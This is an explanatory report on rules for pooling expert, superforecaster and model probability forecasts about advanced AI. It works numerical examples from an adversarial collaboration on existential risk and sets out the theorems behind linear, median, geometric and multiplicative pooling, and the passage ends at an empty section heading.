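# Choosing a pooling rule to combine expert and model forecasts about advanced AI

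## What it means to pool forecasts, and why the rule matters for AI

Forecast pooling, or opinion pooling, combines several probabilities for the same event into one. It is needed when a report or decision requires a single number and the people consulted give several. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate experts who assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a temperature rise of more than one degree within 20 years. The average is 0.5. The median and the other common methods also give 0.5, because the three numbers are spread evenly around one half, so the choice of method makes no difference. But on questions about advanced AI, well-informed people give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and two respectable methods can then produce answers that differ several-fold.

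### The basic terms

In this report, a forecast is a probability that an event will happen, such as 0.2 for rain tomorrow. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's or models' probabilities for the same events into one probability for each event. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean, with or without weights, so 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.3 when the weights are equal.

Many pooling rules use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.39. A probability of one half has log odds of zero. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% down to 0.1% is almost as long as the step from 10% down to 1%, while on the probability scale the first step is a tenth as long as the second. Much of the disagreement about pooling is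 over which scale properly measures the distance between two forecasts.

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. For example, about 20 of every 100 events given a 20% probability should occur. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful, since someone who forecasts the long-run rate of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

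The Brier score and the log score both reward more than that. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.2 therefore scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −1.61 if the event happens and −0.22 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. The log score's penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

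### What goes into a pool about AI

Expert surveys are the most familiar source of forecasts to pool. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The median is itself a pooling rule, so these figures already reflect a choice about how to combine the experts' forecasts.

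Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They often answer the same questions as the experts, and the two groups' forecasts are sometimes close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

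Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce forecasts too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus. The professionals scored 0.26 points higher per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to other kinds, which include most questions about AI catastrophe.

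The remaining input is the quantitative model of AI progress, which at its simplest is a line extended on a graph. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says people who extend such lines have long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. More elaborate models, such as the "biological anchors" model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, estimate how much computation a transformative AI system would need and when developers could afford it. Such a model returns a distribution over dates that depends on assumptions its builder also had to forecast.

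### One disagreement, two answers

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show they can state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put it above 10%.

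The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and met opponents in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

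The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in its summary that many participants did not credit their changes to arguments made during the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring.

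Treat the two final medians as two forecasts, with equal weight. The arithmetic mean is

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10.1%.

Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012014 for the sceptics, so the pooled odds are

√(0.25 × 0.0012014) ≈ 0.01733,

and the pooled probability is 0.01733/1.01733 ≈ 0.0170, or about 1.7%. Averaging the log odds, −1.39 and −6.72, leads to the same place.

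The two answers differ by a factor of six, even though the evidence is the same. The arithmetic mean stays close to half of the larger forecast however low the sceptics' forecast is, while the geometric pool depends heavily on how low it is. If the sceptics had given 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 10.1% to 10.0%, but the geometric pool would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. Both behaviours follow from theorems about the two means, and both have defenders.

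The choice of pooling rule matters when forecasts are far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues had to pool two participants' forecasts as a step in measuring how informative a question was. A sceptic they call Blake gave a 15.0% chance that evaluators would find dangerous capabilities in AI systems by the end of 2030, and a concerned participant they call Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers used the geometric mean of the odds and got 22.2%. The arithmetic mean would have been 23.3%, a difference too small to matter. On existential catastrophe, the same two people gave 0.20% and 22.9%. The arithmetic mean of those forecasts is 11.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.4%.

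Reducing each group to its median also hides choices. Rosenberg and colleagues list all 22 final forecasts, which range from 0.0001% to 55%. The pools below apply the two rules to different versions of these data.

| Forecasts in the pool | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Group medians (20% and 0.12%) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Group means (23.8% and 0.46%) | 12.1% | 3.7% |
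| All 22 individual forecasts | 11.9% | 1.2% |
| The same without the two lowest | 13.1% | 3.0% |

The two lowest forecasts are both 0.0001%. Leaving them out multiplies the geometric pool by two and a half but raises the arithmetic mean by only about a tenth. The exact number of zeros in those forecasts may carry little information. One of the two sceptics was unsure how many to write and decided "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The other first entered a figure ten times too low because of a typo. But people who think an event is practically impossible still have to enter some number, and a rule that treats 0.0001% and 0.1% as the same forecast ignores a real difference of opinion.

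The organisers chose people because they disagreed, taking eleven from each side, so none of these figures is an estimate of what the field as a whole believes. Recruiting different people would have produced a different pooled forecast under either rule.

### Why AI is a hard case

In most areas of forecasting, forecasters could choose between 10.1% and 1.7% by looking at the record. Out of a hundred comparable events, about ten would happen if the first figure were right and about two if the second were. For AI, the record is short. The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy check of its 2022 tournament covered 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and only some of those concerned AI.

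Many of the most important forecasts about AI can't be scored for decades, if at all. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if people survive, and then only in 2100. Artificial general intelligence is hard to observe directly, so the question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is whether more than half of the panellists will agree that it exists. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open, until more questions resolve by 2030, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. Even then, it is unclear how much a good record in 2030 should count for forecasts about 2100.

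AI forecasters also read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks and sometimes look at each other's numbers. This can make averaging less effective, because it works best when errors are independent, so that high and low errors partly cancel. One sceptic in the collaboration doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those who overestimated progress were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

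In the institute's spring 2026 survey, for example, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Any average of the three medians lies between 3 and 3.5 hours, so averaging could not have corrected the forecasts if all three groups were too low.

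These problems are worse because the forecasts disagree so widely. If they all lay between 10% and 30%, a badly chosen rule would do little harm. But they span five orders of magnitude, so choosing a rule means making a substantive judgement about AI risk, which readers of the pooled number seldom see.

### What a pool is for

People disagree about pooling rules partly because they want the pooled forecast for different purposes. Some want a fair summary of the group's views, some want the most accurate forecast available, and others want a number to act on.

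A fair summary of a group's forecasts should represent its members' individual opinions, a standard that Dietrich and List call procedural. This may mean giving everyone equal weight regardless of skill. For the 22 participants, such a summary might be the mean of 11.9% or the median of 2.2%, but neither is very informative because the participants form two clusters and hardly anyone is near the middle. Reporting each cluster's median would be fairer to all of them than any single figure.

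A pooling rule can instead be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts. By this standard, a rule may give most of the weight to a few people, or return a number more extreme than anyone's forecast, if that improves accuracy. Dietrich and List call this the epistemic standard and argue that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. For accuracy, they favour geometric pooling when forecasters share their information, and multiplying the probabilities when each forecaster has private information.

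A pooled forecast that people will act on has to suit the decision they face. Committee members may adopt a pooled figure when acting for the group and keep their own opinions afterwards, which Dietrich and List call a compromise rather than a consensus. How much the pooling rule matters then depends on the decision. A government that spent on prevention in proportion to the risk would spend about six times as much at 10.1% as at 1.7%. But Blake, the sceptic, thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high. Someone who reasons that way about existential catastrophe does not need to choose between 1.7% and 10.1%.

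CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance rather than randomness, so it would give decision-makers two probabilities instead of one. In its example, a die has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls belief, and at most 4/6, which it calls plausibility. Reporting both figures is more honest about what nobody knows, but an official who has to set a budget will still need a way to turn them into one.

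## Averaging probabilities and taking the median

The best-known pooling rule is the weighted average. Dietrich and List trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. If n forecasters give an event A the probabilities P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A), linear pooling returns

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weights belong to the forecasters and stay the same for every event in the set. The result always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest.

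### When the average is exactly right

Suppose that exactly one of several models of AI progress is correct and nobody knows which. The probability of an event is then the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its model is correct. This weighted average is the linear pool.

An official who thought the concerned camp and the sceptics equally likely to be right about AI would therefore put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10.1%, the arithmetic mean. On this reading, the sceptics' exact figure should hardly matter, because a 50% chance of a 20% risk is already a 10% risk.

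If the weights are probabilities, evidence should change them. Say two models start with equal weights, and the first gave a 90% chance that AI would solve some benchmark this year while the second gave 30%. AI solves it. The first model's weight should rise to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, credit Raiffa (1968) with the general result that a linear pool stays consistent with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, if each forecaster's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. The pool is generally inconsistent with Bayes' rule if the weights stay fixed.

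This justification suits models better than people. At most one of two models with incompatible assumptions can be correct, and the chance that both are wrong has to be forecast separately. But two people may each know something true that the other doesn't, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is right, and averaging their probabilities needs a different justification.

### Two requirements that only the average meets

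One such argument starts from two requirements that a summary of a panel should meet. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the forecasters give to that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all forecasters agree on every probability, the pool gives those same probabilities.

Someone summarising a panel has good reasons to want both. A summary that departed from a unanimous panel would be hard to present as the panel's view. Eventwise independence lets the organisers take one question at a time, and it prevents the choice of other events on the questionnaire from changing the pooled answer. In Dietrich and List's example, adding hail to the list of events cannot change the group's probability of snow. In an AI survey, the pooled chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030 would stay the same if the organisers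 split "after 2030" into two periods.

Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that only linear pooling meets both requirements when there are three or more possible outcomes. A short sketch of the proof uses three outcomes, A, B and C.

1. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of A is some function of the forecasters' probabilities for A alone. B and C have such functions too. By unanimity preservation, an outcome to which everyone gives zero gets zero in the pool.
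2. Let everyone give B zero. The pooled probabilities of A and C must then add up to 1, so the function for A determines the function for C. Letting everyone give A zero shows that the function for B determines the function for C in the same way. A and B therefore share one function, and swapping the roles of the outcomes shows that C shares it too. Call it D.
3. Now let the forecasters spread their probabilities over all three outcomes, with x the list of their probabilities for A and y the list for B. By step 2, the pool gives C the probability 1 − D(x + y). Since the three pooled probabilities add up to 1, D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y).
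4. A function that turns sums into sums in this way, and never leaves the range from 0 to 1, must be a weighted sum of the individual probabilities. If everyone is certain of an outcome the pool must be too, so the weights add up to 1.

The theorem also rules out varying the weights by subject. Many people would like to do this because an AI researcher may be the better judge of what systems will be able to do, and a political scientist the better judge of how governments will respond. Suppose two forecasters give three outcomes probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If we weight them equally on the first two outcomes but use only the second forecaster's figure for the third, the pooled probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

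The proof doesn't work with only two outcomes. The pooled probabilities of yes and no must still add up to 1, but many rules meet that condition, including geometric pooling. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether 10.1% or 1.7% is the better answer to a single yes/no question about catastrophe. It applies when someone wants separate probabilities for extinction and for an unrecoverable collapse, and wants the two to add up to the total.

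Eventwise independence is also a stronger requirement than it looks. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what the forecasters think about snow and about wind separately. Most real panels leave such combinations off the list, but this doesn't always avoid the problem. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, proved that similar requirements still force linear pooling on many of these shorter lists, while other lists allow non-linear rules. They also found that where the requirements force linear pooling of probabilities, their counterparts for yes/no judgements force dictatorship, in which one person's opinion decides everything.

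### The median and the trimmed mean

Surveys of AI experts usually report medians, as the expert panel on catastrophe did. The community prediction on Metaculus is also based on a median, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. The main attraction is robustness. If the two sceptics who answered 0.0001% in the adversarial collaboration had answered 0.1% instead, the median of all 22 forecasts would still have been 2.2%. The median also avoids part of the quarrel over scales, because the middle forecast is the same person's whether one ranks probabilities or log odds. (With an even number of forecasters, someone still has to decide how to split the difference between the middle two. With two forecasters that is the entire problem.)

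The median resists extreme answers, but it can be sensitive to who took part. If five people answer 1% and five answer 20%, the mean and median are both 10.5%. Adding another person at 1% moves the median to 1%, and adding one at 20% instead moves it to 20%, while the mean only moves to 9.6% or 11.4%. Opinion about AI risk can be similarly split, so a median near the gap between two camps may mostly reflect which camp had more participants.

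The median's other weakness follows from the theorem. The median respects unanimity and treats each event separately, but it isn't a weighted average with fixed weights, so with three or more outcomes it must sometimes produce numbers that don't add up as probabilities must. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among three periods in which some AI milestone might arrive, where the last period is open-ended and includes "never".

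| | First period | Second period | Third period | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.0 |

The medians add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so they give two different answers for the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of the second period. Adding the medians for the first two periods gives 0.6, but the forecasters' own probabilities of arrival by then are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which have a median of 0.7. Medians can also add up to more than 1. For example, the medians of the forecasts (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) add up to 1.35.

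Metaculus tells its users that the medians in a group of related questions "are not constrained to sum to 100%". It later introduced a multiple-choice format in which each forecaster's own probabilities must add up to 100%, but this doesn't guarantee that the medians will. All three forecasters in the table meet the condition, yet their medians sum to 90%, so someone still has to rescale them. Dividing each median by 0.9 gives a third per period here, but it violates eventwise independence, because the figure for the first period now depends on what people think about the other two. Similarly, a panel's conditional medians for risk if AI progress is slow and risk if it is rapid don't, in general, combine into its median for overall risk.

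A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends starting with equal weights and using a trimmed mean when combining five or more forecasts. Where most forecasts are small, trimming both ends equally lowers the result. Without the highest and lowest of the 22 forecasts, the mean falls from 11.9% to about 10.3%, entirely because of dropping the 55% forecast. Trimming each outcome separately can also leave probabilities that don't sum to 1. With three forecasters, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts gives the median.

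### Why averages of good forecasts are too timid

The mean returns proper probabilities, but Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts, each given a positive weight, is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended this work from yes/no events to forecasts of quantities.

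Imagine two forecasters who both judge 1,000 new AI systems, half of which will pass a test. One sees only how much computing power went into training each system, and the other sees only a few early results. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, so each forecaster gives every system either an 80% or a 20% chance of passing and is perfectly calibrated. Assume also that the two clues' errors are unrelated, both among systems that pass and among systems that fail.

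| Forecasts | Systems | Number that pass | Share that pass | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 340 | 320 | 94% | 80% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 340 | 20 | 6% | 20% |

When both clues are favourable, the evidence is stronger than either forecaster knows, and the average takes no account of that.

A short calculation shows that the problem is general. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, m their average with weights w and 1 − w, and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Calibration makes the covariance of each forecast with the outcome equal to the forecast's own variance. It follows that

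Cov(Y, m) = Var(m) + w(1 − w) × (average of (p − q)²).

If m were also calibrated, the last term would be zero, which happens only if the two forecasters never differ. If they do differ, the frequency of the outcome rises, on average, by more than one point for each point the pooled forecast rises. In the example, the pooled forecast rises by 30 points, from 50% to 80%, while the share of systems that pass rises by 44 points.

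Averaging also widens forecasts of a quantity, such as the length of task an AI system can complete. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, points out that the variance of the pooled distribution exceeds the average of the individual variances whenever the forecasters' means differ. If two forecasters expect 2 hours and 6 hours, each with a standard deviation of 1 hour, the equal-weight pool has a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 2.2 hours. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes trimming the outer forecasts to counter this widening as well as to protect against odd answers. For yes/no questions, the usual correction is extremizing, which pushes the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1.

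How much this counts against averaging depends on the forecasters. Gneiting and Ranjan note that real forecasts are rarely ideal. When individuals are overconfident, the extra spread from averaging partly offsets their overconfidence, which helps explain why linear pooling has worked so well in practice.

The theorem also fits the dispute over AI catastrophe poorly. It assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that they differ because they hold different evidence. But the sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed widely after sharing arguments for eight weeks. Two people who draw the right conclusion from the same evidence can't be that far apart, so at least one camp must be badly wrong, which is much closer to the case in which averaging is exactly right. Also, nobody knows the base rate that an underconfident forecast of AI catastrophe should move away from.

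### Whether averaging can be defended as a route to the truth

Dietrich and List accept linear pooling as a fair procedure but not on epistemic grounds, because it may not reflect the information behind the opinions. They imagine a panel of climate experts who each started with a much lower probability for an event and raised it to 0.9 because of private evidence. Together the experts know more than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 0.9, but an average of their probabilities can only be 0.9. Dietrich and List conclude that unanimity preservation, which seemed the safest of the requirements, is wrong for groups whose members hold different evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a smaller case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly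 less confident, even though the colleague's agreement seems to be a reason for more confidence.

Defenders of averaging answer with two results about accuracy, both of which Elkin and Pettigrew set out. Pettigrew proved the first in 2019 for a broad class of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score. If a group's pooled probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. No such alternative exists if they are a weighted average. This is a good reason not to attribute a non-linear pool to a group whose members must be able to endorse it.

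However, it does little to settle the choice between 10.1% and 1.7%. On a single yes/no question, every number between two forecasts is a weighted average of them. Linear pooling would give 1.7%, the geometric answer, if the concerned camp had about 8% of the weight. So there is no alternative that both camps would expect to be better than 10.1%, and the same is true of 1.7%.

The second result, known as the diversity prediction theorem, compares the squared error of the mean with the errors of the individuals:

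error of the mean = average individual error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

So unless all the forecasters agree, the mean gets a better Brier score than a forecaster picked at random would get on average, whatever the outcome. In the example of the 1,000 AI systems, each forecaster scores 0.160 and the mean scores 0.131, even though it is miscalibrated. Using both clues properly would score 0.118, so averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement without requiring anyone to know how the clues are related.

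Elkin and Pettigrew add that no other rule offers this guarantee, but their proof concerns quantities that can take any value. The outcome of a yes/no question is either 0 or 1, so other pooled figures can also meet the guarantee. For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, any pooled figure between about 9.5% and 14.1% will have a lower squared error than the average of the two forecasters' errors. The mean of 10.1% is in that range, but the geometric pool of 1.7% is well below it and would do worse than a randomly picked forecaster, on average, if the catastrophe happened. This favours averaging for someone who knows nothing about the forecasters. But beating a random pick is a weak standard, and anyone who knows how the forecasters got their evidence can hope to do better.

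Elkin and Pettigrew also present a result that counts against averaging. Suppose a local official with no opinion about a housing project consults two experts. The official would adopt either expert's probability after hearing only that expert, and the average of the two after hearing both. Dawid and colleagues (1995), and several philosophers since, showed that no coherent set of prior probabilities allows all of this unless the official is certain in advance that the experts will agree. The reason is the same one that makes averages timid. Adopting each expert's probability on its own treats each expert as calibrated, but the average of two calibrated probabilities isn't itself calibrated if the experts might disagree. Switching to another formula may not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Snow Zhang has shown that a large range of them fail the same test.

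## Averaging log odds and multiplying odds

An average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident because it doesn't account for how separate pieces of evidence add up. Two other rules multiply the forecasters' odds instead of adding their probabilities, as linear pooling does. Geometric pooling averages the log odds, and multiplicative pooling sums them. The choice between them depends mostly on whether the forecasters share the same evidence or each have some that the others lack.

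### How geometric pooling works

If n forecasters give an outcome x the probabilities P₁(x), …, Pₙ(x), geometric pooling returns

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and c is a single number that makes the pooled probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1.

Without c, the results aren't probabilities. The two camps' median forecasts of existential catastrophe are 20% and 0.12%, and the plain geometric mean of these is about 1.5%. Their forecasts of no catastrophe are 80% and 99.88%, which have a geometric mean of about 89.4%, so the two results add up to only 90.9%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 1.5% if we pool the chances of catastrophe, but 10.6% if we pool the chances of no catastrophe. The total falls short of 100% whenever forecasters disagree, because the geometric mean of unequal numbers is always smaller than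 their arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means add up to exactly 100%.

Dividing both results by 0.909 gives 1.7% and 98.3%. The geometric mean of the odds also gave 1.7%, and the two methods always agree on a yes/no question. The pooled odds are the pooled probability of yes divided by the pooled probability of no, so c cancels:

pooled odds = (p₁/(1−p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1−pₙ))^wₙ.

With three or more outcomes, rescaling can change a probability on which the forecasters agree. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) gives an example in which one forecaster assigns three outcomes probabilities of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and another assigns them (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Both put the first outcome at 25%, but the geometric pool puts it at 26.1%, because their disagreement about the other two lowers those outcomes' geometric means, and rescaling then raises all three probabilities so that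 they sum to 1. If the organisers had asked only whether the first outcome would happen, the pool would have been 25%. Geometric pooling therefore violates eventwise independence, and anyone who uses it has to fix the list of outcomes first.

### Evidence that everyone sees

Geometric pooling is externally Bayesian, which means that pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Suppose a report appears that is three times as likely to be published if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the likelihood ratio of 3. The concerned camp's forecast rises from 20% to 42.9%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.36%.

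| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25.1% | 21.6% |

The geometric results match because updating before pooling multiplies the pooled odds by 3^w₁ × 3^w₂, which is 3 when the weights add up to 1. If each weight were 1, the same report would multiply the pooled odds by 9.

Dietrich and List defend the property partly as a protection against manipulation. If the order of pooling and updating matters, someone who controls relevant information can influence the group's answer by choosing when to release it. For example, if an AI survey pools forecasts with an arithmetic mean, its organiser has this power when they hear of a striking new result the day before the survey closes.

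Dietrich and List credit Genest (1984), among others, with showing that geometric pools are externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian rule and gave conditions under which the rule must be geometric. Some of the other rules are geometric pools whose weights vary with the forecasts, and Dietrich and List consider the conditions that exclude them too technical to be compelling. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), gave a simpler argument for questions with at least three outcomes. He required the rule to be externally Bayesian even for evidence that rules some outcomes out completely. The rule must then be a geometric pool with fixed weights that add up to 1, provided that small changes in the forecasts never make the pool jump and that the pool gives every outcome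 the same probability when all the forecasters do.

External Bayesianity is of limited use for AI forecasts because it assumes that forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence points each way, even if they disagree about everything else. With AI, they often disagree about the evidence too. If the concerned camp thought a new report was nine times as likely given a coming catastrophe as otherwise, and the sceptics thought it irrelevant, an equally weighted geometric pool would update as if the likelihood ratio were 3, which neither camp believes.

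External Bayesianity also constrains how the pool should update but doesn't fix its starting value, because any fixed weights satisfy it. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, warn that the pooled result depends heavily on the weights. Raising the concerned camp's weight from a quarter to three quarters moves the geometric pool of the two medians from 0.45% to 6.2%. The same change only about triples the arithmetic mean, from 5.1% to 15.0%. External Bayesianity is therefore a reason to average log odds, but not a reason to prefer 1.7% to 6.2%.

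### Evidence that only one forecaster has

In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, half of which pass a test, two forecasters saw different clues and both gave some systems an 80% chance of passing. Of those systems, 94% passed. Geometric pooling would have returned 80%, just as averaging did. Multiplying the odds gives the right answer here, since 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 4 × 4 gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

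It does so because the prior, the probability before anyone saw a clue, was one half. For the general case, let o be the prior odds that all the forecasters share. Forecaster i then sees private evidence with likelihood ratio Lᵢ and reports the odds oᵢ = o × Lᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is given, someone who had all of them would hold the odds o × L₁ × … × Lₙ. Since each Lᵢ equals oᵢ/o,

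pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / oⁿ⁻¹.

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) derives this formula and shows that it doesn't include the evidence itself. A juror who can't describe what was suspicious about a defendant's smile can still convey its full weight as evidence by reporting a probability. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives a similar product formula for a decision-maker who consults independent experts.

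Leaving out the division can be a serious mistake. Suppose two forecasters start from a prior of 10% (odds of 1/9), and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each then reports odds of 1/3, or 25%.

| Method | Pooled odds | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 1/3 | 25% |
| Multiplying the odds | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 10% |
| Multiplying, then dividing by the prior odds once | 1/9 ÷ 1/9 = 1 | 50% |

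Plain multiplication of the odds gives 10%, the same as the prior. Both reports already include the low prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and in this case the second count cancels all the evidence. The error grows with the number of forecasters. If ten forecasters had a prior of 10% and no private evidence, multiplying their odds would give a probability of about one in 3.5 billion.

The correct answer therefore depends on the probability the members started with, which their forecasts don't include. Dietrich asks what a group should believe when every member says 70%. For two members with independent evidence, the formula gives 84% if both started at 50%, 70% if both started at 70%, and 38% if both started at 90%. The last result is below 70% because each member found separate evidence that lowered their probability.

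Dietrich and List base multiplicative pooling on an axiom they call individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the pooled result to be the same whether one forecaster learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that the only rules satisfying this axiom multiply the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, multiply the product by a fixed factor for that outcome, and rescale. Dividing by the prior is one choice of that factor. Geometric pooling violates the axiom because if one member of an equally weighted panel of ten learns something with a likelihood ratio of 3, the pooled odds are multiplied by only about 1.12 rather than 3. Dietrich showed in 2019 that shared evidence calls for weights that add up to 1 and private evidence for weights that each equal 1, so no rule handles both.

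The multiplicative formula is a poor fit for panels on AI risk because their members have no agreed prior and read many of the same papers. Multiplying counts a shared paper once for every member who has read it. The next table pools the two camps' medians, 20% and 0.12%, as if they rested on independent evidence and a shared prior.

| Assumed shared prior | Pooled risk of existential catastrophe |
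|---|---|
| 50% (plain multiplication) | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

Someone who can choose the prior can get almost any answer. For forecasters who began with different priors, Dietrich and List suggest pooling the priors geometrically and then applying each person's change in odds. This requires each forecaster to report what they believed before seeing their private evidence, which few people who have thought about AI for years could do reliably.

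### Whether the order of consultation should matter

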